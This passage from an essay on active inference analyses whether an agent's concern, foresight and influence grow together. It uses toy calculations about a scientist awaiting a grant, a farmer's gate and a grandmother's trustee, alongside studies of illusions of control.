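| 0.5 (indifferent) | 0.44 | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 2.24 | 0.30 |
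| 0.999 | 4.58 | 5.43 | 0.30 |

Her scores get worse as she cares more, but the gap between them stays the same. Now suppose the committee has not met yet, and she could raise her chance to 40% by staying at home to finish a supporting letter. With a preference of 0.9, the probability that she stays at home rises to 0.36, and with 0.999 it rises to 0.48. The strength of her concern now affects her choice because her model links what she cares about to something she can do.

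An agent can therefore have preferences about outcomes it cannot influence, but a preference changes its behaviour only if the agent believes it can influence the outcome. This argument follows from the standard formulas, though none of the work on light cones or active inference discussed here states it. Everitt and colleagues prove something similar for agents that maximise expected utility: an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of causes runs from its decision through that variable to something it values. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) illustrates the two kinds of concern with a lecturer, separating what she would change if she had magical control over it from what she can change through her actual decisions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the condition to intention, so the scientist could hope for the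 grant after the committee has met but could not intentionally bring it about.

The same is true of intended states. If an agent cannot reach its intended state from where it is, working backward from that state will never mark any of the states the agent can move to next. All its actions then receive the same penalty, so the penalty has no effect on which action it chooses.

### When a settled outcome still affects the choice

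The cancellation holds only if the preference is about the settled outcome alone. If the scientist would rather be with friends when she hears bad news, her chance of a grant will affect where she spends the evening. She still can't change the committee's decision, but her preference also depends on who she is with when she hears it, and she can change that.

The argument also depends on the agent's model distinguishing what an action causes from what is only correlated with it. An agent that confuses the two, like the student who thought a ski trip would help her graduate, may act on a preference about something it can't affect.

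Another exception arises when the preference is about outcomes, in the technical sense of observations, instead of latent states. An agent with such a preference can avoid bad news by not looking. Suppose the committee's letter has arrived and the scientist can open it or leave it on the table. Her preferences are 0.5 for reading good news, 0.1 for reading bad news and 0.4 for no news. Opening the letter has a G of 1.21, even after a reduction of 0.61 for what she would learn. Leaving it shut has a lower G of 0.92, so she will probably do that, although it doesn't improve her chance of a grant. If her preference were for having the grant, and she measured risk over states, the two options would have the same score.

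### Believing in influence that does not exist

The probabilities in G come from the agent's model, so a false belief in influence affects choice in the same way as a true one. Suppose the committee has already met, but the scientist believes that staying at home with a lucky candle will raise her chance of getting the grant from 30% to 40%. Her scores are the same as when she could finish the supporting letter, and she stays at home with probability 0.36. Her concern about the grant therefore affects what she does even though she cannot affect the outcome.

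Such beliefs are easy to produce. *Behavior and illusions* traces the study of superstition to B.F. Skinner's experiment with pigeons, whose behaviour coincided with food by accident. *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs* describes an experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, who asked volunteers how much a switch controlled a lightbulb. The bulb lit up about 60% of the time whether or not they pressed the switch. Volunteers who held more superstitious beliefs tended to think the switch had more control.

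Some psychologists attribute illusions of control to an inflated view of our own powers. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, tested another explanation, that people notice real coincidences between their actions and events. In their study, 48 adults moved a hidden hand in a circle while watching a dot on a screen. In half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and in the rest it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. People said they were in control in 88% of the trials where the dot followed their hand and in 36% of the replays.

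They made this mistake more often when the dot happened to move like their hand. A model that used only this resemblance accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between people in the strength of the illusion, and adding a general tendency to claim control did not improve the model. The participants had nothing at stake, however, so the study does not show whether people think they have more influence over things they care about.

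An agent can correct a false belief in its influence only by sometimes not acting. If the scientist lights the candle every time she applies for a grant, she never finds out how she would do without it. An agent that underestimates its influence can also stay wrong, like the one that never tried a door it wrongly believed was locked. Underestimating may be the more harmful mistake. Yon and colleagues cite models of learning in which agents that underestimate their control miss rewards, while agents that overestimate it do not suffer.

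### Whether concern can outrun foresight

An agent can have preferences about times it cannot foresee, such as the hope that humanity will survive for another million years. It is less clear whether such preferences can affect its behaviour.

The agent that solved every Tower of Hanoi problem looked only one move ahead, but it also worked backward from the goal, using precise knowledge of which arrangements led to which. Its concern therefore went further than its forward search but stayed within what it knew about the future.

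The corridor agent with a graded preference also looks one step ahead and reaches a goal nine steps away, but it does so without working backward. Removing its preference about where it will be in nine steps would not change its first move, because it compares only the cells it could be in next. Its effective concern therefore extends one step. The designer supplied the rest of the foresight, knowing that each cell was closer to the goal than the one before.

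To act effectively on its concern for the future, an agent needs to predict what difference its action will make, which can be much easier than predicting the outcome. A driver who puts on a seat belt can't predict whether she will be in a crash today. She only has to believe that the belt makes her more likely to survive one. Similarly, someone can save for old age without knowing what they will need the money for.

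Delegation extends this. Suppose a woman wants to pay for whatever her grandson most needs when he turns twenty. He could need any one of four things, which she considers equally likely, so a gift chosen now has a 25% chance of being the right one. She could instead leave the money with a trustee, who will ask him at the time and whom she considers 80% likely to choose well. If she has a preference of 0.9 for meeting his need, G is 1.19 for the gift and 0.04 for the trustee. She knows no more about what he will need, but the trustee can respond to that need when it arises, as the regulator responded to a force it had not predicted.

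She still needs some foresight, but about the trustee. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), which applies active inference to people working with robots, describes trusting a technology as having precise beliefs about how it will behave. The same description fits trust in a trustee, a pension fund or a court. If the grandmother thought the outcome she wants was no more likely with the trustee's help than if she did nothing, her preference would count equally for both options and give her no reason to hand over the money. Pezzulo and Levin point out that people organised in societies can control events much farther away than an individual can. In their example of world food prices, an individual can help keep prices stable without foreseeing them, if they can predict that the institutions they support will make stable prices more likely.

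### Do the three grow together?

The cases so far suggest that foresight, concern and influence can be separated, but in active inference they are linked. The agent uses the same transition matrices to predict what will happen and what its actions will change, and it combines these predictions with its preferences in a single score, G. Improving the model can therefore improve both foresight and influence.

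Simulations by Friston and colleagues show that learning can let an agent use more of the influence it already has. Their maze agent could plan its long routes only after exploring to learn which squares were black. Their Pong agent did not know at first that it controlled the paddle, but it learned to return the ball. Its commands had moved the paddle from the start, so learning did not increase its causal reach.

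Doctor and colleagues argue that concern drives foresight and influence. In their view, an agent that cares about something has a reason both to measure it and to change it, while wanting knowledge for its own sake gives the agent no reason to change anything. Pezzulo and Levin add that pressure also comes from other organisms. Once an organism's actions affect others over a larger area, or their actions affect it, it has to learn to predict their responses, and a stronger neighbour forces it to improve again.

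We can test how closely foresight, concern and influence are connected by changing one thing at a time in the example of the farmer and the gate. In the starting case, he looks through the fog, the sheep will pass in ten hours, his preference for a shut gate is 0.9, and there is a 5% chance per hour that a walker switches the gate between open and shut.

| Change | Foresight: looking now (bits) | Influence: setting the gate (bits) | Effective concern: probability that he shuts it now |
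|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| The fog lifts | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| His preference rises to 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| He can come back an hour before the sheep | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| A stiffer latch cuts the hourly chance to 1% | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The first two changes each affect one measure. When the farmer can come back later, his influence rises but his preference stops affecting what he does now. Only the latch increases all three measures, by making the world more stable without giving him any new ability.

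The shared model therefore allows foresight, concern and influence to grow together but does not require it. This is an inference from the formulas and a toy example, so it does not show how often they grow together in living things. Evolution may well favour agents in which they do, since foresight about things an animal can't affect and doesn't need wastes energy.

Learning can even reduce effective concern. If the scientist finds out that the committee has already met, or that her candle does nothing, her preference for the grant stops affecting what she does that evening. Information by itself also doesn't lead to influence. Nuijten and de Vries found that agents in the Reactivity Maze gained very little from seeking information when they could not make later actions depend on it.

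### How the main accounts would answer

Read strictly, the phrase "measure, model, and try to affect" in Levin's original definition requires all three at once, so the eclipse lies outside the astronomer's boundary and the blocked pipe lies outside the gardener's. A grant that the scientist tries to affect with a candle would still lie inside the scientist's boundary, because trying does not require success. The definition allows for cases where foresight, concern and influence do not occur together, but gives no way to describe them. The later, many-dimensional account by Pezzulo and Levin would describe them as differences in the shape of an agent's cone, though it does not say which dimensions depend on which.

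Doctor and colleagues would accept that concern can extend beyond influence, but they also claim that expanding concern expands intelligence. They say the Bodhisattva vow makes a person's care cone infinite as soon as they commit to it, though they acknowledge that the person will in many ways carry on as before and that their physical cone stays limited. The vow therefore greatly increases concern without immediately increasing foresight or influence. It could lead to both later if it changes what the person studies and does, but then the study and action would be causes too, along with the concern.

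Friston and colleagues' definition of intentional behaviour ties concern closely to foresight, because it requires precise beliefs about latent states, though they do not discuss the three kinds of reach. On this view, the woman who leaves money for an unknown need would have to intend something more definite, such as that the trustee will have the money. In their Pong simulation, however, the agent had a goal from the first step, before it was able to pursue it. The designers specified its intended states before it had learned what any state looked like, and it kept missing the ball until its model was good enough for it to pursue the goal.
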